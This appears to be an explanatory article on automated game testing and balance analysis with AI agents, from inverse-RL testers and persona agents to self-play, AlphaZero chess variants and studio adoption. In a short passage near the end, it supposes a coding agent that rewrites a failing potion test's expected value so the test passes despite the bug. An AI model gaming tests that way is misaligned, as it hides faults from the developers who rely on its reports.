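*Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer, 2019) compared both kinds of agent with human testers. The researchers made three puzzle games on small grids, each with four levels. In the first, the player takes a key to a door. The second adds a fire to put out, and in the third the player must join two parts of the key. The researchers planted 45 bugs across the games, for instance by deleting a rule about what happens when two objects touch. They explained the rules to 15 people with varying experience of games and testing, let them test however they liked, and recorded 427 attempts.

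The synthetic agents used no human data and worked instead from a graph of the game's story, which the developer supplies. A program lists the routes through the graph and turns each into a series of goals, such as picking up the key and then opening the door. It then makes copies of the series and adds one extra action to each copy, such as attacking the key or walking into a wall. A route with M goals and K possible extra actions gives up to M × K + 1 tests, so two goals and ten extra actions give up to 21. A baseline agent followed the same routes without the extra actions.

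The human-like agents got their goals from the recordings through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary RL starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. IRL starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Here, the reward is a set of weights, one for each kind of interaction, such as touching a wall. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions as likely as possible, assuming that people usually choose the best action but sometimes don't. A standard formula for the probability of action a in state s is

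P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(β·Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, the sum covers every available action b, and β sets how reliably people choose the best action. The study set β to 5. Suppose a tester can go to a wall or a door and chooses the wall. If one set of weights makes the wall worth 1 and the door worth 0.6, the formula gives that choice a probability of 88%. If another set reverses those values, the probability is 12%, so the first set explains the choice better.

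Testers are harder to model than ordinary players because they pursue several goals in one session. A tester might attack a few walls on the way to the door and then attack the key, and no single set of weights explains this behaviour well. The algorithm cuts each recording wherever the kind of interaction changes, then rejoins neighbouring pieces if one set of weights explains them well enough together. Each remaining piece becomes a separate goal. The program also records what the agent has already tested, because otherwise an agent rewarded for hitting a wall could keep hitting the same wall forever.

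For each level, the agents learned from one tester's recordings of the other three, so they couldn't simply replay the tester's moves. An automatic oracle checked every run against the developer's graph and rules, so neither kind of agent had to recognise bugs. The researchers tried both RL and Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses each move by trying out continuations, many of them random.

| Group | First game | Second game | Third game |
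|---|---|---|---|
| 15 human testers combined | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Human-like agents, RL | 100% | About 90% | Fewer than the testers |
| Synthetic agent, RL | 100% | Fewer than the human-like agents | About the same as the human-like agents |
| Human-like agents, tree search, five runs combined | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Synthetic agent, tree search, five runs combined | 100% | 76% | 80% |

The human testers did well as a group because they tried different things, but most of them individually found fewer bugs than the synthetic RL agent.

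The baseline agent shows how much testing differs from playing to win. It finished the first game in at most 15 actions, while some testers spent more than 100 on the same small board. In the second game it found only a little over 40% of the bugs. An agent that imitated people trying to win would probably have missed many of the same bugs, because it would mainly have learned to reach the door. The human-like agents that divided the recordings into the most goals behaved most like the testers and found the most bugs.

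The human-like agents inherited blind spots from the testers. The first game had some fake walls, and one tester hadn't checked every wall. The RL agent that learned from this tester missed the bug, but the tree-search agent found it in some runs because it moved more randomly. The agents also applied a clever test too broadly. When testers found a wall they could walk through, they tried carrying other objects through it. The algorithm didn't distinguish that wall from any other, so the agents learned to try this on walls in general.

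The games were tiny, and even so, some of the RL agents needed up to six hours to learn a series of goals. The results support copying testers' habits more strongly than they support the idea that this method would work in a large 3D game.

### Predicting how hard a level is

To predict difficulty, a studio needs an agent that plays like its customers, including their mistakes. According to *Playtesting* (2021), Gudmundsson and colleagues built one for King, the company behind *Candy Crush Saga*. They trained a neural network on recordings of the game's players to predict the move a person would most likely make, then used it to assess the difficulty of levels.

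According to slides by Asadi (2019), King's network receives the board as more than 100 layers of yes-or-no values and gives a probability for each of 144 moves, the number of neighbouring pairs a player could swap on a full nine-by-nine board. In training, it learns to give a high probability to the move that a person made. It gets no reward for winning, so if people often overlook a good move, the network should learn to give that move a low probability.

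An agent like this can play a new level many times, and its win rate gives an estimate of the difficulty. If it wins a share p of n games, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a win rate of 20%, that is 4 percentage points after 100 games and 1.3 points after 1,000.

A studio can use an agent to predict how often people will win even if the agent wins less often than they do. Suppose people win 60%, 40% and 20% of the time on three levels, and the agent wins 30%, 20% and 10%. The studio can double the agent's win rates to predict the human ones. *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers* (Xiao and Yang, 2024) found a similar pattern when language models played *Wordle* and the card game *Slay the Spire*. The models may play worse than the average person, but their results correlated strongly with how difficult people found the games.

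An average can hide large differences between players, though. A level that half the players always win and the other half always lose has the same win rate as one that every player wins half the time. Anghileri (2018), in a thesis supervised partly at King, trained separate networks on different groups of *Candy Crush* players to capture their different strategies.

### Giving agents different goals

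Before a game is released, a studio may have no recordings to learn from. It can instead write down what different players might want. Holmgård, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics*, did this for *MiniDungeons 2*, a turn-based game about exploring dungeons. A procedural persona is an agent with a utility function, a formula that scores situations according to one type of player's preferences. For the Monster Killer, it is

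U = 0.7·M + 0.3·E

where M is the share of monsters killed and E measures how close the hero is to the exit. The score drops by 5 if the hero dies. The Treasure Collector's formula uses the share of treasures opened in place of M, and the Completionist's uses the share of everything that a player can collect or kill. The Runner just wants to reach the exit in as few steps as possible.

The personas choose moves by tree search. With the standard rule for deciding which moves to explore, they reached the exit in fewer than 15% of games, so the researchers evolved a different rule for each persona. These are the averages over 50 games on each of 11 maps:

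| Persona | Monsters killed | Treasures opened | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 46% | 10% | 100% |
| Monster Killer | 67% | 7% | 73% |
| Treasure Collector | 59% | 35% | 54% |
| Completionist | 66% | 10% | 100% |

Designers can learn about a level by comparing how different personas play it. On one map, all four personas took nearly the same short route to the exit, averaging between 8 and 12 actions, which suggests that the map offers players little choice.

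But a persona doesn't always play as its name suggests. The Completionist interacted with fewer objects than the Treasure Collector, probably because each object adds too little to its score. On a map with six treasures, one treasure adds about 0.12 to the Treasure Collector's score, but if there are 20 objects in total, each adds only 0.035 to the Completionist's. Going to the exit is then often the better choice. The study also had no human players, so it doesn't show that people who like collecting treasure would play like the Treasure Collector.

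### Language models with personalities

A designer can describe a persona to a language model in ordinary words. Maniar and Banatt, who work at Riot Games, gave their agent a file describing its personality. When they told it to win through heroic conquest, it ended the game in a confrontation with the Goblin King. When they told it to avoid unnecessary conflict, it did different quests and ended the game through diplomacy. Agents that take different routes can test more of the game, though Maniar and Banatt don't claim that these agents reproduce human behaviour. *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* (2025) reports a similar benefit on web software, where agents given personas such as an online shopper and a "price manipulator" found largely different bugs.

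Matching real players is harder. *Free Lunch for User Experience* (2025) reports that its simulated players matched their assigned personality profiles up to 82.5% of the time. That figure measures how often an agent follows its assigned profile, and an agent could do so perfectly without playing like real people with that personality.

In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 participants played against three kinds of agent and chose the most human-like. Nine chose the agent that combined a language model for planning with RL for carrying out the plans, five chose the agent that used RL alone, and one chose the agent with hand-written behaviour. However, none of the three had an average human-likeness rating above neutral.

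The most direct comparison with real opinions comes from board games. In *MeepleLM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 150,000 player reviews, sorted into five personas. The model reads a game's rules and predicts how each persona would rate and review the game, but it doesn't play. They tested it on 207 other games, generating 100 reviews for each with the same mix of personas as the real reviews.

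GPT-5.1, which had no such training, tended to give middling scores, which hide disagreement between players. If half of them rate a game 3 and half rate it 9, a model that always predicts 6 gets the average right but matches no player's rating. The Wasserstein distance measures this error as how far the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the real spread. It is 3 in this example, and across the test games it was 0.95 for GPT-5.1 and 0.22 for MeepleLM. MeepleLM was only slightly better at ranking games by quality, with a Kendall's τ of 0.28 against 0.26, and both figures are low. A studio could use such a model to anticipate complaints, but shouldn't rely on it to predict which of two designs players will prefer.

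### Choosing an agent for the job

*Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019) describes how EA chose agents for four games. It distinguishes skill, which is how efficiently an agent completes its task, from style, which is how the agent engages with the game. How much of each an agent needs depends on the question it is meant to answer.

The designers of *The Sims Mobile* wanted to know whether different careers took similar effort to complete. The rules were fully known, so the researchers used the A* search algorithm, which needed no learning or human data.

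For another mobile game, researchers wanted to know how a competent player would progress. Agents that received the complete game state, including a list of valid actions, learned faster and did better than agents that received only what a player could see or remember. The more limited agents sometimes kept attempting actions the game didn't allow, which made the researchers wonder whether people had the same trouble. After collecting more feedback from human players, the designers concluded that the game needed clearer visual cues. An agent with the full list of valid actions would have been much less likely to reveal this problem.

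The designers of an open-world shooter wanted to see it played in particular styles, such as sneaking past enemies or sniping from a distance. Writing a reward for each style would have been difficult, so the agents learned from about five minutes of demonstrations. Training took a few hours on one ordinary processor. When an agent did something wrong, a designer could take over and show it what to do. Such an agent is useful for repeating a known style of play, but five minutes of demonstrations give it few examples of unexpected play to learn from.

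To find exploits, a studio should start with an agent that only tries to score and, if it has testers' recordings, add agents trained on them. In the fourth game, a team sport, Zhao and colleagues rewarded an agent for scoring and for winning the ball, and penalized it for losing the ball. One version learned to wander around its own half with the ball until time ran out, because the computer-controlled opponents never chased it there. The researchers treated this as a training failure because they wanted a useful teammate. It would have been a valuable discovery for a tester, since a human player who was ahead could use the same trick to run down the clock.

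## How do simulated players reveal an unbalanced game?

A balance exploit, such as a weapon that is too strong, doesn't crash the game or break its rules, so checks for crashes and broken rules don't catch it. The imbalance shows up only in the results of many matches, and simulated players can play thousands of them before the game is released.

### What a win-rate table shows

Suppose a fighting game has three weapons. Among players of equal skill, the weapon in each row beats the weapon in each column this often:

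| | Against sword | Against axe | Against spear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Axe | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Spear | 60% | 40% | 50% |

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own. Here, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each weapon a third of the time. Every weapon then wins 50% of its matches, so neither player gains by switching. If one player used the sword half the time and the other weapons a quarter of the time each, the opponent could win 52.5% of matches by always choosing the spear.

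Now suppose an update reverses one matchup, so that the sword beats the spear 60% of the time. The sword then beats both other weapons, and at equilibrium players use only the sword, because anyone who switches to the axe or the spear against it wins only 40% of the time.

Average win rates partly hide this. Against an opponent who picks weapons at random, the sword now wins 56.7% of the time, the axe 50% and the spear 43.3%. The axe looks fair, but it is a bad choice once opponents have settled on the sword. Definitions of dominance can miss this too. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines one option as dominating another if it has a better chance of winning against every opponent. The sword doesn't dominate the axe in this sense, because both beat the spear 60% of the time.

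Some imbalances leave every weapon in use. If the spear still beat the sword, but only 55% of the time, the equilibrium would be 40% sword, 20% axe and 40% spear. *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) makes the general point that a game can be imbalanced and still give every strategy a place in high-level play.

The table itself can be wrong if it comes from too few matches. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a study of the Pokémon card game, shows that if a strategy falls short of the equilibrium win rate by g, it stays out of the equilibrium as long as every entry in the table is off by less than g/2. The axe falls 10 points short, so it stays out if every error is below 5 points. The standard error is about 5 points with 100 matches per pair of weapons, which is too large to be safe, and about 1.5 points with 1,000.

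The same study found that people play a deck called Dragapult although its expected win rate is below the equilibrium's. They may like the deck or own the right cards. People's choices may therefore differ from the winning choices that an equilibrium identifies.

### Why self-play finds the strongest option

Self-play trains an agent against copies of itself, including earlier versions. Strategies that win more often become more common, and the copies then have to deal with them. In a simple model of the game with the stronger sword, each weapon's new share after a round is its old share times its win rate against the current mix, divided by 50%. The sword starts at 33.3% and wins 56.7% of the time, so its share rises to 37.8%. After ten rounds its share is 79%, and after twenty it is 97%.

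In the balanced game, no weapon can dominate like this. An agent trained only against its latest copy might cycle from sword to spear to axe and back to sword. Also training it against older versions makes this less likely, because the agent has to keep beating strategies it has already met.

A self-play agent needs no recordings of people, so unlike the human-like agents, it doesn't inherit players' blind spots. But *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that self-play looks for the most robust solutions rather than all the ways to beat an opponent. Once the sword dominates, further training reveals little about whether the axe is too strong against the spear, so the designers have to weaken the sword and train again.

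### Taking an option away

Counting how often agents use an option is a poor measure of its importance. In chess, players move their knights far more often than their kings in many phases of the game, but the ability to move the king is still important. *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play* (Jaffe, Miller and colleagues, 2012) instead proposes denying one player an option, letting the opponent know about the restriction and exploit it, and measuring how often the restricted player still wins.

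In the weapon example, restricted play gives these win rates:

| Weapon denied | Balanced game | Game with the stronger sword |
|---|---|---|
| Sword | 46.7% | 40% |
| Axe | 46.7% | 50% |
| Spear | 46.7% | 50% |

In the balanced game, losing any weapon causes a 3.3-point drop. In the unbalanced game, losing the sword causes a 10-point drop, and losing either of the other weapons causes none.

Jaffe's dissertation, *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods*, applies this method to *Monsters Divided*, a card game that teaches fractions. Each player has a red, a green and a blue monster, plus power cards that change a monster's fraction. When the power card added ½, a player who never used green won 13.5% of games, while players who never used red or never used blue each won less than 8%. Green was too weak, since it was the easiest monster to do without. When the card added 2 instead,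 all three restricted players won about 10.8% of games.

Designers can also restrict a simulated player to random moves to see how much skill matters, or to looking only one move ahead to see how much planning matters. In one version of the game, a simulated player that never used a certain power card on its own monster won 47.4% of games, so that use of the card was nearly worthless. The researchers went through about twenty versions before they had one worth testing with people.

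These figures came from exact calculations of the best play, which are possible only in small games. Perfect players can also be a poor guide to real ones, because losing an option may hurt a perfect player much more or much less than a real one. In a game without chance or hidden information, such as chess, perfect play would produce the same result every time, so the win rate would be a poor measure of balance. For larger games, Jaffe suggests Monte Carlo tree search, whose strength a designer can adjust by changing the number of continuations it tries.

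### Chess with different rules

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, starts with only the rules of a board game and learns by playing against itself. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained it separately on classical chess and nine variants. For each set of rules, it then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. The researchers varied the first ten moves on each side because the games would otherwise have been nearly identical.

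They measured the advantage of moving first by White's expected score, which is the share of games White wins plus half the share drawn. A score of 50% means no advantage. These are the results for classical chess and five of the variants:

| Rules | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Torpedo: pawns can always move two squares | 56.8% | 54.0% |
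| Semi-torpedo: pawns can also do so from their third rank | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Pawns can move back one square | 51.1% | 50.1% |

Torpedo chess clearly favours White. Some of the other differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, no castling and the stalemate rule produced fewer draws than classical chess at both speeds. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same work, reports that the stalemate rule led to 2.4% fewer draws at one second per move but only 0.8% fewer at one minute. For each of the four variants, it gives a probability of at least 99.9% that the draw rate is lower than in classical chess for the fast games, and at least 87% for the slow ones.

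A game can look balanced overall and still contain one very bad option. In a chess variant where pawns can move sideways, White scored 50.5% at one minute per move. But when Black played the Chigorin Defence opening, AlphaZero won every game as White in a small, preliminary sample. White's advantage built up slowly, without an obvious tactical blow, so human players might have taken a long time to notice it.

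People tried one of the variants, no-castling chess, at a tournament in Chennai in January 2020, and 89% of the games had a winner. This agrees with AlphaZero's results, in which the rule reduced draws, but these were blitz games, which give players little time to think, and there was no matching event under classical rules. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, expected more games to have a winner until players had worked out new openings, so the draw rate might rise again as they learned.

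### Searching for better numbers

Once simulation has revealed an imbalance, a program can also look for a way to correct it. de Mesentier Silva, Fontaine and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta*, tried this on the card game *Hearthstone*. They used three decks of very different strength. In simulated games, the hunter deck beat the paladin deck 6.7% of the time and the warlock deck 3.8% of the time, while the paladin beat the warlock 73.8% of the time. They measured imbalance as

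F = √(4/3 × Σ(w − 0.5)²)

where w is the win rate in each of the three matchups. F is 0 if every matchup is even and 1 if every matchup is completely one-sided. The original decks scored 0.78.

An evolutionary algorithm then generated lists of changes to the cards' cost, attack and health. It kept the lists that made the matchups more even, combined them and added random changes. The best list brought F down to 0.006, but it altered the cards by 403 of a possible 540 points, which would have made many of them unrecognisable to players. When the researchers also rewarded small changes, they got an F of 0.008 with only 154 points of changes.

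Part of that success was luck. With 100 games per matchup, random variation would typically give even three perfectly balanced decks an F of about 0.1, and a search that tries thousands of lists will find some that happen to score much better. When the researchers retested the best list from the first search, it scored 0.063. The decks were still far more even than before, but a studio should confirm such results with new games.

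Designers may not want even matchups. In the balanced version of the weapon game, no matchup between different weapons is even. *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* therefore lets designers draw a graph of which strategies should beat which, and by how much. A program then adjusts the game until simulated results come as close to the graph as possible.

Every test takes time, especially when people have to play. Active learning reduces the number of tests by using earlier results to choose each new one. In *Automatic Playtesting for Game Parameter Tuning via Active Learning*, Zook, Fruchter and Riedl (2019) applied it to a shooting game in which enemies attack in waves. They wanted players to be hit exactly six times per wave, and could change the speed, size and firing rate of enemy bullets.

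The most successful method adds a bonus for uncertainty to each setting's predicted score. It tests the setting with the highest value of

μ + κσ

where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty and κ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose κ is 2. A setting with a predicted score of 70 and an uncertainty of 5 gets 80, while one with a predicted score of 60 and an uncertainty of 15 gets 90. The program tests the second setting, because it might turn out to be much better than predicted.

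The data came from 991 waves that 138 people had played with random settings. The researchers measured how well each method chose useful results from them. After about 65 waves, the program's prediction error was 203, compared with 268 for random choice, which still had an error of 239 after 280 waves. The experiment shows how to reduce human testing, but the program had to choose from waves that people had already played.

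### Language models as players

*RuleSmith* (2026) combines this kind of tuning with simulated players. Two language models read the rules of *CivMini*, a small strategy game, and play its two factions, the Empire and the Nomads. A program adjusts 12 numbers, such as damage and the cost of units, and runs more games with the settings that look most promising. The models need no training on the game, but they receive strategy advice along with the rules.

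Under the researchers' original settings, the Empire won every game. After about 3,500 games of tuning, it won 47.6% of 500 new games. Three separate runs also ended close to 50%. A variation that chose settings differently seemed to reach perfect balance during tuning, but the Empire then won 57.7% of 300 new games. As in the *Hearthstone* study, small samples had made a setting look better than it was.

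Three people also tested the rules by playing 60 games against each other, and the Empire won 53.3% of them. This is encouraging, but with so few games the true win rate could easily be anywhere from about 41% to 65%.

### When the simulated players are too weak or too narrow

Simulated balance depends on how well the agents play, especially relative to each other. In *RuleSmith*, changing the skill of both sides together made little difference. Under the same rules, the Empire won 51% of games when the larger model played both sides and 53% when a smaller one did. But when the rules were tuned with the larger model as the Empire and the smaller one as the Nomads, they came to favor the Nomads to make up for the weaker model. Under those rules, the Empire won only 29% of games when the larger model played both sides, and 6% when the models swapped sides.

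A studio could make this mistake without noticing if one faction is harder for its agents to play. The *Hearthstone* results may contain an example. The hunter deck in the three-deck test, which a program played aggressively, won 14% of games against a field of twelve decks. Another hunter deck, which a program played more defensively, won 50%. The decks had different cards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. Still, some of the first deck's weakness may have come from poor aggressive play, and an update that strengthened it based on these simulations could make it too strong for people who play it well.

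Self-play can also concentrate on a narrow style. When White opens a classical chess game by moving the king's pawn two squares, AlphaZero strongly favours the Berlin Defence. Tomašev and colleagues estimated that, over the next ten moves on each side, over 300 times as many sequences are plausible in AlphaZero's play after a knight opening as after the pawn move. The Berlin Defence is sound, but a designer who studied only these games would learn little about Black's other replies.

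Chess programs have also misjudged a good counter-strategy. Kramnik recalls that engines in the 1990s rated the Berlin Defence endgame as an advantage of about one pawn for White. He trusted his own judgement and used the defence successfully against Garry Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match. Modern engines rate most of the resulting positions as equal. A designer who relied on the older engines would have misjudged that opening's balance too, although those engines hadn't learned by self-play.

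Developers of live games often deal with imbalances after players have found them. *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship* (2026) found that updates to *League of Legends* before its annual championship mostly weakened the characters that teams were already picking or banning most. The study doesn't show whether simulated players would have identified the same characters earlier.

Players also adapt to each update by looking for new decks that make the most of the changes, but the *Hearthstone* experiments assumed that everyone would keep the same deck. Three decks could be evenly matched and all lose to a fourth that nobody had built yet. De Mesentier Silva and colleagues suggest evolving new decks after each set of changes, which would give a studio a chance to find that fourth deck before its players do.

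## How far have game studios adopted testing agents?

Several large publishers now use AI to test commercial games, but mostly for routine work, such as checking that a character can reach every area it should. They have published little about how many bugs this finds. The most detailed account comes from EA, which turned to learning agents because its games had outgrown manual and scripted testing.

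EA's shooter *Battlefield V* had 601 features to test. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) estimates that testing them all by hand would take about half a million hours, or around 300 years of work for one person. In a 2021 talk, *Towards Advanced Automated Game Testing with AI*, Gisslén and Tollmar quote another estimate for the same game. Testing every map and mode for one hour takes 2,304 hours, so doing it daily would take 288 people working eight hours each.

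### A learned pilot for scripted bots

Several EA games already shared scripted bots called AutoPlayers. A tester gives a bot an objective, such as defending a point or following another player, and existing code determines how the bot pursues it. One part of that code, the locomotion system, steers the bot along a path and has separate versions for walking, driving and flying.

The scripts handled the helicopters in *Battlefield 2042* poorly. Early in development, even expert players found the helicopters very hard to steer, and the developers kept changing how they flew but didn't have time to rewrite the scripted controls after each change. *Dead Space* (2023) had a similar problem in its zero-gravity sections, where the player can move and turn in any direction and keeps drifting.

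Gillberg and colleagues replaced only the locomotion code for these situations. A *Battlefield* bot still walks to the helicopter under the old system, and a neural network trained with RL takes over the controls once the bot is in the pilot's seat. The network receives values such as the helicopter's speed, rotation, height above the ground and position relative to the next two waypoints. Its reward at each step is

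r = a/ℓ + b·φ + c·δ + g

Here ℓ is the distance from the straight line between the previous waypoint and the next one, φ measures how directly the helicopter faces the next waypoint, δ is how much closer it got during the step, and g is a bonus for arriving. The weights a, b and c set how much each part counts. If a is 1, the first term is worth 0.5 points at two metres from the line but only 0.05 at twenty metres. The agent also loses points for flying sideways or upside down, which usually ends in a crash.

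This reward teaches the agent to fly where the developers expect. That suited the purpose of checking that helicopters could reach every intended place without getting stuck. But it makes the agent less likely to come across unusual glitches, such as one that happens only when a helicopter lands upside down.

The training also took place away from the real levels. To run more agents at once, the researchers built a flat test range without textures or obstacles, so the agent couldn't discover a hole in a wall on the real map during training. The researchers then put the trained network into the game, where it stopped learning. Gisslén and Tollmar describe almost the reverse for curiosity-driven exploration: testers want the data that agents collect during training, and the final model may be useless.

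### Keeping a trained agent working

Production work was less encouraging than Bergdahl and colleagues' earlier argument that retraining was easier than rewriting scripts. Gillberg and colleagues warn that a model trained early in development will almost certainly need retraining, which can mean readjusting the rewards, observations and algorithm settings. They found it virtually impossible to train in code that other developers were changing every day. They advise copying the most stable version of the game, getting training to work on that copy, and only then accepting updates.

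Learning from human demonstrations would have needed less training time, but the researchers had trouble recording any because the helicopters were still too hard for people to fly. Any later change to the game would also have made the recordings obsolete.

Speed was another problem. The team ran 250 agents on five servers in *Battlefield 2042*, a multiplayer game where one copy can hold many agents, but only seven in *Dead Space*, which is single-player. Running a game faster than normal can also produce more data, but when the team sped up *Battlefield*, parked helicopters fell through the ground at the start of each session. A testing agent might have reported this as a serious bug, although players would never see it at normal speed.

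The trained network also has to be fast enough. EA's automated tests allow each bot less than 100 microseconds per decision, about 0.6% of a frame at 60 frames a second. This limited the researchers to networks with at most about a million parameters. They didn't give the agent images, because drawing a separate view for each of 250 helicopters was impractical and any change to the artwork could have made the agent perform worse.

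The team also needed training to give similar results each time, so it preferred PPO to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learned from less play by reusing old experience but gave less stable results. Unstable training is especially a problem for testers because, if an agent starts crashing helicopters after an update, the cause could be a fault in the new flight code or a bad round of retraining. With an unchanged script, retraining can't be the cause, though the script might be out of date.

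Gillberg and colleagues conclude that adding RL to an existing system of scripted bots is possible but difficult. EA's testers gained bots that could handle vehicles and zero gravity, where scripting had become impractical. The researchers give no figures for bugs found or hours saved, so other studios can't judge from the study whether the effort would be worthwhile. They also found only a few published examples of RL in game production. Ubisoft trained agents to play its multiplayer game *Roller Champions*, and *Gran Turismo 7* shipped with an agent trained to beat professional players, although playing well is a different task from testing.

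### What other companies have announced

Square Enix, the publisher of *Final Fantasy*, has set the most specific target. It wants to automate 70% of its quality assurance (QA) and debugging tasks by the end of 2027, according to its *Progress Report on the Medium-Term Business Plan* (2025). More than ten people from the company and the Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory at the University of Tokyo are developing the technology, which uses generative AI.

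Square Enix did not explain in that document how it counts tasks, which matters because the share of tasks automated can be very different from the share of hours saved. If a game has 700 simple checks that take five minutes each and 300 harder ones that take an hour each, automating all the simple ones would automate 70% of the tasks but save only about 16% of the hours.

Kotaku asked whether the target was a real plan or a way to impress investors. Square Enix's *Progress Report on the Medium-Term Business Plan* (2026), published the following May, did not mention the QA target. Its example of AI at work was a tool for giving lettering instructions in manga. But the company was still working on automated testing. In August 2026, Takeshi Aramaki, who runs its AI and engine development division, showed a tool built on Google's Gemini models at a Google event in Tokyo. According to Automaton's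 *Square Enix debuts AI-powered QA testing platform* (2026), which draws on a report by the Japanese site ITmedia, the tool watches the game screen, works out the situation and moves the controller. A video showed it checking the in-game map and controlling a character by itself.

The Japanese government is also subsidising a Square Enix platform meant to automate testing, from designing tests to playing the game, spotting graphical bugs and checking text. The site Automaton infers that this is very likely the same tool. A demonstration shows that the tool can play a game, but not how much of the company's testing it has taken over.

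Google Cloud's *How Capcom Is Leading the Way for Enterprise Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Capcom's agents do more than 30,000 hours of playtesting a month, equivalent to about 41 copies of a game running day and night. At that rate, they would complete the half a million hours of testing estimated for *Battlefield V* in about 17 months. But an hour of an agent's play may be worth much less than an hour of a human tester's time, especially if the agent keeps repeating itself. Google sells the software involved, and its article doesn't report how many bugs the agents found.

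Some of Capcom's agents look at the screen and try to tell deliberate effects, such as the atmosphere of a horror game, from technical faults. At this scale, even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. A program that checked one frame per second for 30,000 hours a month and wrongly flagged one clean frame in 10,000 would raise about 10,800 of them each month.

Haddick (2026) reports in *Team Ninja Is Using AI For Quality Assurance* that Team Ninja, the studio behind *Nioh*, also uses AI for QA but insists that people make the creative choices.

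The evidence from China is more concrete. NetEase has tried Wuji on its commercial games, and TITAN, the agent in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, is already in commercial use. WeChat, which Tencent owns, has a tool that found thousands of bugs in small games. Tencent also sells testing services to other developers through WeTest, and even its advertising is mainly about routine work. It describes an agent that enters a dungeon, finishes a battle and leaves evidence of what it did, and says the benefit is that the agent takes over slow, repetitive jobs.

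Smaller studios can now try such agents without building their own. In 2026, the developer Ramen VR released Autopilot under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. According to the PlayGround.ru news report *Разработчики из Ramen VR представили открытую ИИ-систему Autopilot для автономного тестирования игр*, Autopilot starts a project inside the editor, analyses its source code and explores its levels. Access to the game's source code should help, since the best model in GBQA found more bugs when it had the code and design documents.

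In September 2026, the company also launched a broader product for building games in Unity and Unreal Engine (Takahashi, 2026, *Ramen launches Aura 1.0 to push agentic AI in game development*). It includes automated playtesting (Daws, 2026, *Ramen Aura automates Unity and Unreal Engine playtesting*). However, an agent that tests its own work may repeat its mistakes. If it misunderstood how a door should behave when it wrote the code, it could judge the faulty door to be correct.

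### Testers' jobs

PC Gamer's *Square Enix aims to have AI doing 70 percent of its QA* argues that the company could hardly reach its target without laying off most of its QA workers. Square Enix said it wanted efficiency and a competitive advantage, but did not say how many testers it would employ. It announced the closure of overseas development studios in the same document, but attributed the closures to a plan to consolidate development in Japan.

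Supporters of automation argue that testing can be repetitive and boring, according to VGC's *Square Enix says it wants generative AI to be doing 70%*. Gisslén and Tollmar promise that automation will leave more time for meaningful testing and make employees happier. Such fears and hopes are predictions, not measurements of what has happened to testers so far.

Automating 70% of the tasks would not necessarily remove 70% of the jobs. If the amount of testing tripled at the same time, the remaining 30% would be almost as much work as people do now, and someone would also have to review the agents' reports. But studios might need different people for that work. Gillberg and colleagues point out that most game developers lack the expertise to write good reward functions, and that RL systems often depend on the specialists who set them up.

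### Scripts against agents

Some practitioners think studios should put more effort into ordinary automated tests. Andrew Fray, a game automation consultant, calls such tests "faster, more specific and more accountable" than testing agents in the description of his November 2026 AI and Games Conference workshop, *Creating test automation feedback loops with agents and GameDriver*.

For example, a scripted test of the potion that should restore 25 health can load a character with 50 health, make it drink the potion and check that its health is now 75. The test takes moments and does the same thing every time, and a failure points straight to the potion. A testing agent may have to find a potion first, and may drink it at full health, when the effect wouldn't show. If the agent reports a fault, a person still has to check whether the report is right.

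The usual objection to scripts is that people have to write them and keep rewriting them as the game changes. Fray proposes using coding agents for this work. In the workshop, he planned to script part of a real smoke test (a quick check that the basics work) by hand, then have a coding agent script the rest. He also planned to have an agent search the record of past code changes for bug fixes that deserve a permanent test. Fray earns a living from test automation and was demonstrating a commercial tool, GameDriver, so he has a financial interest in this approach. Still, if agents can maintain scripts with little human work, one of the main arguments for RL testers becomes much weaker.

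When tests are easy to change, a coding agent can also change them to match a bug. Suppose a game update breaks the potion so that it restores only 5 health, and the test fails because health is 55. An agent told to get the tests passing might change the expected value to 55. The test would then pass with the bug and fail if someone fixed it. Preventing this requires a person's review or a separate statement of what the potion should do.

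EA's researchers agree with much of Fray's case. They recommend setting up a scripted system first and using RL only where scripts fall short, because many tests need a degree of control that scripts provide best. They and Fray disagree mostly about how often scripts still fall short once coding agents are writing them.

### Why exploit search is still mostly research

Searching for unknown exploits is harder to automate and budget for than testing actions such as flying to a waypoint or drinking a potion, because developers can't specify in advance what the search should find. A studio can count how many of its 601 features passed today, but a week of exploit search that finds nothing might mean either that the game is sound or that the agent is poor.

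The hockey study came close to production, but the researchers ran it on an old version of the game with known exploits. Capcom's system does more than follow a fixed route. According to Google Cloud, some of the system's agents use past data to predict where a game is likely to break and send test bots there. This should help find familiar kinds of fault, but is less likely to lead the bots to kinds that nobody has recorded.

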